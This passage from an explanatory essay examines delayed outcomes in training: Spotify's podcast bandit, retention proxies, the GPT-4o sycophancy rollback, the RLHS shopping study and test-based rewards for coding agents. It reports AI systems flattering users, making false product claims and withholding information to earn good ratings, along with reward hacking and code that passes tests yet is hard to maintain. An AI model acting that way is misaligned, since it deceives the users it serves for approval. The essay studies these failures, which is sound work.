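The day-two version did about as well as the impatient bandit for the first month, then settled on a few shows that were not the best. More data couldn't correct this because the program was accurately learning the wrong quantity. In the later paper's runs, the day-two version did no better than the delayed one even in the first 60 days, so its early success may depend on the setup.

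Zhang and colleagues also tried a catalogue of 60 shows in which a new show replaced the oldest one every day. The delayed version did very badly because each show left the catalogue at about the time its first complete rewards arrived. Over 340 days, the impatient bandit had less than half the cumulative regret of either the delayed or the day-two version.

Most of the method's advantage came from the prior. When the researchers replaced the fitted prior with a generic one that contained no information about how listening usually develops, the impatient bandit did about as badly as the version that waited.

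### The live test

Spotify then ran a two-month randomised A/B test on a system serving hundreds of millions of users. The test changed the order of podcasts on one home-page shelf, which shows up to 20 podcasts the user hasn't yet played. Both versions ranked each podcast by the probability that the user would try it, multiplied by the number of days they would be expected to play it if they did. The control version estimated the expected number of days only from people who had first played the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave new shows a standard value. The treatment version used the filter to include people who had started more recently.

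| Change relative to control | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Times a recommendation appeared on screen | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| First plays per appearance | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days played within 60 days, per appearance | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes played within 60 days, per appearance | over +50% | over +10% |

New shows appeared about as often in both versions, so the gain came from choosing better shows and matching them to the right people. The figures for new shows imply that each first play led to at least 15% more days of listening, and the rest of the gain came from more people trying the shows. Across the whole shelf, first plays fell slightly while later listening rose, so a team that judged the change by first plays alone would probably have rejected it.

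The live test had no version that ranked shows by a short-term measure, because earlier work at Spotify had found that 60-day rewards did better. The comparison with a short-term proxy therefore rests on the offline runs and that earlier work. The live test also didn't include Thompson sampling. Deliberate exploration was not a priority for the team, so both versions ranked shows by their best estimates, without random draws. The results support learning from partial histories, but they don't show how much the bandit's exploration would add.

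### A forecast that later results correct

The day-two proxy uses early listening in place of the reward, while the impatient bandit uses it as evidence about the reward until the reward itself arrives. Suppose a show ends its first episode on a cliffhanger, and most listeners return the next day but then lose interest. The day-two proxy keeps recommending the show, because each new group of listeners also returns the next day. The impatient bandit starts with a high forecast too, but lowers it as the first listeners drop away. Value functions in reinforcement learning are also forecasts that later rewards correct.

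This makes the method less dependent on the assumptions behind a surrogate index. Spotify's reward is the sum of the daily results, so it is fully known for those listeners by day 60. McDonald and colleagues note that if the reward only approximates some further goal, the surrogate assumptions apply again.

The correction also works more slowly for the prior than for a single show. If many producers began using cliffhangers, the system would overrate each of their new shows until its first listeners stopped returning. This error would recur with every release until Spotify refitted the prior to complete histories of the new kind of show, which take 60 days to collect. The offline tests provide little evidence about this risk because their old and new shows were only a few months apart. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guarantee of when past data will produce an accurate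 prior.

The system only selects among existing shows, so it can't create one designed to do well only in its first week. Producers can make such a show if they work out what gets shows recommended.

The method also ignores how recommendations to the same person affect each other. The mathematical model treats every recommendation as going to a different user, and the live system scores each show separately. Someone who takes up a second daily news podcast may stop listening to the first. The method then credits the second show with all its days of listening, without counting the listening the first show lost. The gains in the live test could therefore include listening that moved from one podcast to another.

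### Retention as a proxy on other platforms

Even a perfect forecast of 60-day listening would not show whether people were glad they spent the time. A single episode may change how someone looks after their health but barely affect the measure. Other platforms mostly use similar measures of continued use, often over shorter periods. *SWIM* (2026), a method for ordering videos on the Chinese app Kuaishou, uses a seven-day measure as its indicator of long-term retention. In a week-long test, retention rose by 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%) and time spent in the app rose by 0.351%.

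*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) trained a recommender at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, to predict whether users would return to content they had already seen. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited content rose by roughly 1%. This is good evidence that the system could raise the measure it was trained on, but weaker evidence that users benefited.

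Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for early behaviour that predicts a lasting return to Pinterest. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week, about 4% of whom became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted this change. Clicks also predicted it when the data were scaled one way, but they predicted a lower chance of it once the analysis accounted for how much each person had seen. These are correlations, so rewarding the behaviour may not cause people to return.

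One of the resulting rewards penalised recommendations that users opened and closed within a second. The first version improved the overall figures for Pinterest's home feed, but longer measurement showed retention falling among less active users, who matter most for a retention measure. Wang and colleagues found that a half-second limit worked better for these users. In a month-long test of the revised version, the trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both less active and more active users.

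Platforms can also ask users directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trains a recommender on survey answers and reports improvements in watch time, seven-day retention and users' stated satisfaction. Survey answers measure satisfaction more directly than clicks do, but they are far scarcer, and people still give them soon after watching.

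*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence on how often short-term measures mislead, collected at a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants thought that changes rarely help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The participants also found that it was often hard to improve on the short-run version of the target measure by using a more elaborate index. But systematic public evidence is scarce, and companies usually stop experiments with obviously bad early results, so long-run results are missing for most of those experiments.

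The known reversals often involve content quality. Facebook turned off some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. YouTube reduced recommendations of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. In both cases, a system trained on the first month's activity would have learned to recommend more of the low-quality content.

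Goodhart's law applies to retention proxies too. One participant described a platform where use on day 7 predicts use on day 60. The team could raise day-7 use by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without giving anyone a better reason to return on day 60. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that platforms need some long-running experiments to check their proxies, and that experiments on one kind of change, such as notifications, may provide little evidence about another, such as ranking.

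## Ratings given before advice is tested: GPT-4o and a shopping assistant

Spotify can see each day whether a listener has returned to a podcast, but a company that runs a chat assistant may get only a thumbs-up click, which records what the person expects from the advice before acting on it. An assistant trained on such clicks can get more of them by giving better advice or by making people more optimistic about its advice.

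In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had moved some way in the second direction, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the effect of early ratings is hard to separate from the rest. A research group at Princeton isolated that effect more cleanly with a simulated shop, where they could compare a customer's rating with the true value of the purchase.

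### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate good answers, then used reinforcement learning with several rewards, which covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and made changes involving memory and fresher data.

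The updated model was noticeably sycophantic and tried to please users at the expense of helping them. It flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that several together may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed that the changes had collectively weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

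An example with invented numbers shows how adding a reward can do this. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's primary score by 0.2 and raises its thumbs score by 0.5. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, a flattering answer loses 0.18 and gains 0.05, so training discourages flattery. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, it loses 0.14 and gains 0.15, so training slightly encourages flattery even though the primary signal still penalises it.

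OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

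The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Daily return is a slower measure than a thumbs-up, but it was misleading in the same way. The investigation also reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, which is a more definite diagnosis than the one in OpenAI's own account.

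Delay was probably only part of the problem, since many users noticed the flattery within a day or two and complained. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests in its commentary on the release that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A rater would have less reason to enjoy praise for a stranger's business plan, but would still have to guess whether the business would succeed, so using different raters would not remove the need to forecast.

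### OpenAI's promise on long-term satisfaction

OpenAI admitted in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said it was revising how it collected and used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It gave no details of the new measures, the period they covered or their weight in training, so outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI has kept this promise. In the same post, OpenAI said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but also that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

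That evidence is ambiguous, since the April version had apparently made users more likely to return each day. The commercial pressure to raise usage also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, the default model from August 2025, was less validating and that some users found it colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

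Using experts instead of ordinary users may not be enough to correct early ratings either. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared language models' advice with popular Reddit replies, and preferred GPT-4o to the later GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. They too judged the advice before anyone had acted on it, though they may have been right that GPT-4o's was better overall.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

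In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that this weakness is inherent in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on human ratings. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The final version appeared in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2026.

They separate a conversation from the period afterwards, in which the user acts and experiences the results. The user's utility is the total benefit during that later period. The user can't know it at the end of the conversation, and can only estimate it from what they now believe. Liang and colleagues call this estimate the foresight value. Leaving out some of their notation, it is

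foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from b(s | conversation).

Here s is the true state of the world, such as which features a television has, and U(s) is the benefit the user can expect in that state, given what they do next. The user's belief about the state after the conversation is b. The hindsight value replaces that belief with a separate model's estimate of the world:

hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from W(s).

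W is a world model, a program that predicts outcomes. The developer doesn't give W the conversation as input, so what the assistant tells the user can't change W's estimate of the state.

In both formulas, the conversation affects what the user does, as good advice should. But in the foresight value it also affects how well the user expects any choice to turn out. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without a purchase 0. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer leaves and expects 0. If it says that one set has 8K and the customer is 95% sure this is true, the customer buys it and expects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

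Training on foresight therefore favours the false answer by 0.90, although the customer will get −1. Training on hindsight favours the true answer by 1. If false answers sometimes appear by chance and earn higher ratings, the update makes them more likely, even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

The incentive depends on how easily the customer can check a claim. If the shop displays prices, the customer would notice a false one immediately, and it would earn nothing. Advice about careers, health or money is often hard to check during the conversation, and its quality matters most when the user acts on it.

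### The simulated shop

The shop has ten product categories, including televisions, laptops and refrigerators. In each conversation it offers three options, each with a price and eight features. A feature may be present, absent or not specified. Only the assistant sees the full list. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also prefers the cheapest suitable option.

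Liang and colleagues score each purchase on a scale from −1 to 1:

- An option that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Buying nothing scores 0.
- A suitable option scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one example, two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

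All the training feedback came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. It played the customer, decided what to buy, simulated the outcome and judged the service. For each judgement, it compared conversations with two shops and chose the more satisfactory one. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and another 1,000 for validation. In the RLHF version, the judge compared the conversations before learning how the purchases had turned out, whereas in the new method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it learned the simulated outcomes first.

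Most of the tests used partial hindsight, in which customers find out about the item they bought but not about the alternatives. The researchers also tried an "oracle" version that revealed everything. They trained some assistants with PPO, a policy-gradient method that learns a reward model from the comparisons and uses it to score new answers, and others with DPO, which adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons.

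With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

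An average of −0.71 is possible only if at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Nearly all of them were very satisfied at the time. Hindsight training made the average purchase slightly better than buying nothing. That is a large improvement, but the assistant is still a mediocre adviser.

DPO with immediate feedback did somewhat less damage, with a true utility of −0.51. PPO may do worse here because the policy is rewarded for new answers it produces during training, which gives it more opportunity to find answers that the reward model overrates. As in the shop, RLHF raised immediate satisfaction and lowered true utility for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

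The training also affected performance outside shopping, though less strongly. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on question-answering tasks from HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting invented claims. Its accuracy was 57% before the shop training, 50% after RLHF with immediate feedback and 58% after RLHS, which uses hindsight feedback. On TrustLLM, another benchmark, its average score for avoiding invented claims was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. RLHF did not make every score worse, but the HaluEval result suggests that learning to mislead shoppers can make a model less accurate on other tasks.

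### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people recruited online. They used ten shopping scenarios and assigned 20 people to each, half with an RLHF assistant and half with an RLHS one. Participants received a requirement, chose questions about features or prices from a short menu, and read answers the assistant had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, gave a second rating, and chose whether to keep or return the item.

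| Measure | RLHF assistant | RLHS assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings are practically the same: they differ by 0.05, with a standard error of roughly 0.14 given about 100 people per assistant. A company that ran an A/B test on these ratings would have found no clear difference between the assistants, although participants who used the RLHF assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Their immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with how good their purchases were.

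The difference in utility is 0.59, with a standard error of about 0.11, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in these ten scenarios. The result is less certain for other products, because ten people answering about the same television don't provide ten independent tests of the assistant.

The outcomes also came very quickly. The median participant finished in 4 minutes and 54 seconds, was paid $1.10, and did not have to live with the television they chose. The outcome was only whether a listed feature was present. The study shows that people revise their ratings when they learn they have been misled, and that training on simulated outcomes can make an assistant mislead them less. It did not test whether the results of a decision like a career change can be simulated.

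A separate check compared the simulated judge with people. In ten further scenarios, 30 people each chose between two shops, and the majority always agreed with the model's choice. The model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten out of ten is encouraging, but it would not be very surprising if the true rate of agreement were 75%. Agreement about which shop seems more satisfactory is also little evidence of whether a simulator can predict late outcomes.

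### What an inaccurate simulator can and can't do

Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight helps even when the world model is inaccurate. The world model's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant has no incentive to distort the world model's predictions. The results support this claim. True utility was 0.12 when the assistant's own 7B model simulated the outcomes, compared with 0.18 for the 70B simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

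The argument works best for random errors. Suppose the simulator gives the wrong verdict on 20% of purchases, whatever the product. An unsuitable television then earns −0.6 on average instead of −1, and a suitable one at the best price earns 0.6 instead of 1. Buying nothing still earns 0. The three results stay in the same order, so training still moves in the right direction, but it needs more samples because the differences are smaller and the rewards noisier.

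Systematic errors are more dangerous, because an assistant can learn to exploit them without influencing the simulator. For the person deciding whether to open a bakery, success might score 1, failure −1 and staying in the job 0. If 40% of such bakeries succeed, opening one has an average score of −0.2. A simulator that estimates the success rate at 70% would give it 0.4. Training would then reward the assistant for persuading more people to open bakeries, even though it can't change the simulator's estimate. A surrogate index used as a reward has the same weakness.

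Keeping the simulator independent is also harder outside a shop. The simulated shop has a product list before the conversation begins. A simulator for the bakery decision would need to know about the user's savings, skills and neighbourhood, most of which would come from the conversation. If the developer gives the simulator the conversation, the assistant can influence the forecast through the questions it asks and how it summarises the answers. Without the conversation, the simulator has to forecast the result for an average person.

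Even in the shop, the judge sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so a pleasant manner can still raise the rating. The judge also can't penalise a fault that doesn't show in the outcome. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with partial hindsight described the $950 model as the only one that met the requirement. The customer bought it, and would later have found that it did have adjustable racks. The purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81, but the judge could not have learned about the cheaper model from the partial outcome. Hindsight had removed the reward for making a false claim about the product, but the assistant could still benefit from withholding information about the others.

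*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users on records of real conversations, with hidden notes on how the user evaluates each answer. Their ratings match human judgements better than those from models that are only instructed to act as users. A simulated customer trained this way would react more realistically, but if it accurately imitated people's immediate ratings, it would also reproduce their forecasting errors. Improving hindsight requires better predictions of what happens afterwards.

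*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gets hindsight from a real user's next message instead of a simulator. If someone asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a paragraph and complains, the method computes how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer had it seen the complaint. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the problem, so training discourages them. But this works only for faults that the user notices before the conversation ends, and a customer who believes a false claim about a television has no reason to complain yet.

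### Waiting two weeks

A few researchers have waited for real outcomes. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of GPT-4o's personal advice with 2,302 people in the UK. The researchers measured well-being after the conversation and again two weeks later, as described in Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. By then, 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it, and the rate was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

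In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), participants who received personal advice showed no significant long-term improvement in well-being over a comparison group that had casual conversations with the AI. The advice may still have helped, because two weeks may be too short for the benefits of a career decision to appear, and a general measure of well-being can miss a benefit confined to one problem. The trial shows that people follow such advice often enough for its quality to matter, and that following it is not evidence that it worked.

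A developer could wait for follow-ups like these and use them as rewards, but the rewards would reflect only consequences that appear within two weeks.

### Harms that build up over many conversations

Liang and colleagues prove a bound on how far a limited view of the future can mislead. If an evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the comparison between two policies can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

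where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. They use this to show that a sufficiently long view brings feedback arbitrarily close to the ideal.

Waiting for more hindsight can take a long time, however. Suppose each step is a day, daily benefits lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99, so that the largest possible total is 100. After 30 days of hindsight, the bound is still 73, and reducing it to 1 takes about 458 days. These are worst cases, and the value of most advice about televisions will be clear well before then. The bound covers only what happens after the evaluator stops looking. It assumes that the consequences within those N days are correct, so it doesn't account for a simulator's mistakes during that time.

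Some possible harms to chatbot users develop over months. Denton and colleagues review evidence on users' skills, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives. A year-long study of AI use among cancer specialists found early productivity gains alongside a gradual loss of expertise. People who use AI to fill a gap in their skills can feel competent without learning, and those who regularly turn to it for comfort may become dependent on it.

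A simulated outcome for one conversation would tend to miss these harms even if it were accurate. Suppose a student asks an assistant to write an essay, which saves three hours but reduces the student's writing skill by 0.1%. The simulated outcome would show a finished essay and perhaps a good mark. After 300 such requests, the student would have lost about 26% of the skill, though no single request had a noticeable effect. The loss appears only if the evaluator considers the whole series of conversations, and the training method then has to assign the loss to the conversations that contributed to it. Rewarding results over a long series can also bring back multi-step reward hacking, because a scheme that succeeds only after many conversations can then earn a reward.

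Anderson and colleagues describe a similar problem with reassurance. Someone repeatedly asks about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest, and the assistant replies that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply may be reasonable, would probably earn a good rating, and might pass a fact-check on its own. But over several weeks, the replies together can delay an honest look at the relationship.

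Some experimental evidence suggests that repeated use changes people. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Their sense of closeness to the AI and their views of its competence and usefulness changed over the week, and repeated exposure mattered more than whether the model had personal information about them. Seeking advice from the AI could also affect how willing they said they were to seek advice from other people. But all three groups in the trial talked to an AI, so these changes may have come from spending five days thinking and answering questions about relationships rather than from the AI's advice.

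Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. In either case, a training signal based on daily return would have scored these users among the highest.

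Some of the slow effects are positive. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that AI companions can reduce loneliness, particularly for people who already have some social contact, and that practising a difficult conversation with an AI can make the real one easier. A policy that simply discouraged frequent use would therefore remove some benefits along with the harms.

### Signals with a longer view

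Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. They suggest asking willing users about their regrets and progress days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate the model, and later to train it if the answers prove reliable. Anderson and colleagues also describe three kinds of training signal with very different costs.

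The easiest method is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. A developer can do this immediately, but someone has to check that raising these scores also improves people's lives. A model could learn to ask users to consider another person's point of view in every reply, whether or not it helped.

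A more demanding option is to train a value function on conversations with recorded outcomes, so that it can predict how a new conversation will turn out from its first few exchanges. The most demanding option is to compare whole conversations once their consequences are known, and prefer those that led to less regret or greater clarity. This avoids judging each reply separately, but training must again wait for outcomes.

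Anderson and colleagues accept that answers to follow-up questions may be sparse, biased and sensitive. For example, if people whose bakeries failed are less likely to reply, the answers will make the advice look better than it was. The researchers propose collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who have agreed to take part.

It is also hard to say whose judgement should define a good outcome. A user may prefer reassurance even after learning that it delayed a difficult decision, and standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them, and let them overrule its objections. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because the company still designs the default settings and describes the choices.

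## Tests that pass today and code that must last: coding agents

Software has a late outcome as well as an early one, which makes programming a harder case for outcome-based training than it looks. A computer can check within minutes whether a program gives the right results, while career advice can take months to prove good or bad. But people keep programs running for years, and each new change depends on whether they, or their AI tools, can understand and extend the existing code. A passed test is an early indicator of that later outcome.

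### How a test result becomes a reward

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. In training, it receives a request, such as a bug report, and a copy of a project's repository, which holds the code and its change history. The agent's edits together form a patch. The training system then runs automated tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected.

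*SWE-Master* (2026), a method for training coding agents, uses what it describes as a standard reward, which is 1 if the agent's patch passes every test and 0 otherwise. Some of the tests failed before the patch, so passing them shows that the agent solved the problem. The rest passed before and must still pass, which shows that the agent didn't break anything they cover. The scheme follows SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported on GitHub.

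*SWE-TRACE* (2026) notes that this reward is the same for a well-designed patch and a poor one if both pass the tests, and that incomplete tests may also accept a patch that does the wrong thing in cases they don't cover.

### Two patches for one request

In one case from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to make a small library that reads schedules for recurring jobs work under Python 3. Python 3 lacks xrange, a function that older programs use in loops. The library's human developer had solved this by defining xrange once at the top of the file, so that it worked everywhere below. The agent replaced xrange only in the part of the file that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this change and for the next one.

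Later additions to the project used xrange again. When the researchers then asked the agent to accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays, it succeeded when it started from the developer's version but failed 8 of 10 tests when it started from its own, because the program stopped at the undefined xrange before it got to the weekdays.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent because the people who wrote the later code were working with the developer's patch. With the agent's patch, they would probably have noticed that xrange didn't work. But the tests had not revealed any difference between the two patches.

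### What maintainers would accept

The maintainers who run a software project usually review a patch before merging it into the main code. They look for faults that tests miss, including code that will be hard to work with later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared maintainers' standards with test results. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% (±19 points) of 18 real tasks. METR's staff reviewed some of the patches by hand and found none ready to merge.

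For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the benchmark. They reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 by humans without being told which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before, so some rejections reflect differences in taste. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, and still found that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

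Poor style was only one of the reasons. Some patches broke other code or failed to fix the original problem, so the tests had missed immediate faults as well as problems that would matter later. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

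A maintainer who rejects a patch as badly organised expects it to cause trouble later, but METR didn't follow the patches to see whether they did. Checking that requires someone to make the next change to the code.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, split into 196 stages. An agent writes a program for the first stage and then extends it as the requirements grow, without ever seeing the tests. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later adds other languages, so an agent that built its program around Python has to rework it.

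Orlanski and colleagues measure how far a program's complexity collects in a few tangled functions. Each function has a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 9 lines each, and one with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions have a mass of 9 each, or 90 together, and the large one has a mass of 200. Erosion is 200/290, or 0.69.

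Average erosion was 0.68 across 15 models, compared with 0.34 across 473 human-run Python repositories. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and 53% of the human projects. Redundant or duplicated code made up 44% of the agents' lines and 19% of the humans'. The comparison is rough, because the agents were building small new programs in a few large steps, while most of the human projects were established. No agent passed every test for an entire problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages.

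Asking for better code improved its quality at the start, but in most cases the code still deteriorated from stage to stage at about the same rate. When told to avoid common kinds of bloat, GPT 5.5 reduced its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but it also passed fewer stages (9.2%, down from 14.8%).

Erosion is only an indicator of later difficulty. Pan and colleagues measured that difficulty more directly, using 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the code left by their own earlier patches. Five coding systems, each run with two language models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. The table shows how often the agent completed the new task and also passed all the earlier tests.

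| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Almost all of the harm came from faults that the earlier tests could detect. The 1.9% is low partly by definition, because success required the agent to repair old failures that nobody had told it about. But these failures also made agents 7.6 percentage points less likely to complete the new task itself. Some of the failures may reflect a mismatch with the developers' choices more than bad code, since 26% involved problems such as missing names or functions called in a different way.

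When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers'. After Pan and colleagues removed tasks that were already solved or that they couldn't check, the agent's code had an advantage of 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 6.1. Cases like the xrange one occurred in both directions. Agents succeeded only when they started from the developers' code in 36 cases, and only when they started from their own in 53. None of six measured properties of the earlier patch, including its size and complexity, predicted when it would hinder later work.

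This is good evidence that tests are a better indicator than the messiness of agents' code suggests, provided someone keeps running the old tests. But the evidence covers only two later changes, and the typical human patch altered 17 lines. A tangled function may become a problem only after twenty changes. Also, the next programmer was always an AI agent, and people may find the same code harder to follow.

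### Twice the output and few reverts

Evidence from a working company is also fairly reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposals to merge a patch) per engineer. Ten months later, output per active developer had reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The researchers attribute a smaller increase to AI use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level in their main estimate.

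Measures of quality showed no sharp decline. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. The share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. Within 14 days of an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same repository than to add a new feature.

Human review declined over the same period. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. A steady merge rate is therefore weaker evidence of code quality. The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At April 2026 usage levels, reverts per developer were up 1.4-fold, while all pull requests per developer were up 1.8-fold.

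Reverts probably happen too early to show whether code will last. Teams tend to undo a change when it breaks something soon after release. The agent's xrange patch broke nothing at first, so nobody would have had reason to revert it. Once other code depends on a change, it is harder to undo, and a team is more likely to add another fix on top. The number of AI-written changes also grew most steeply after November 2025, so much of that code was less than six months old when the data ended.

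Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, more than total pull requests did. The data can't show whether this was an early sign of trouble or developers were using AI to clear old bugs. He and colleagues describe merges, reverts and follow-up fixes as short-term proxies that miss maintainability. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, which their evidence supports, but leave open whether problems could emerge more slowly. They also cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no extra difficulty extending code written with AI help.

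### Does training on tests make code worse?

All these studies examine finished models. They show that passing tests doesn't guarantee good code, but they don't show that training models to pass tests caused the faults. The models could have learnt to write verbose code from the human code they were first trained to imitate.

Training on tests could make code worse if messy patches pass more often than tidy ones. Suppose a model writes both kinds equally often and gets a reward of 1 for a patch that passes and 0 for one that fails. If both kinds pass 60% of the time, their average rewards are equal and training favours neither. But if messy patches pass 70% of the time and tidy ones still pass 60%, perhaps because copying code that works is safer than reorganising it, the overall average reward is 0.65. Messy patches then earn 0.05 more than average and tidy ones 0.05 less, so training makes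 messy patches more common. Whether real messy patches have such an advantage would have to be measured.

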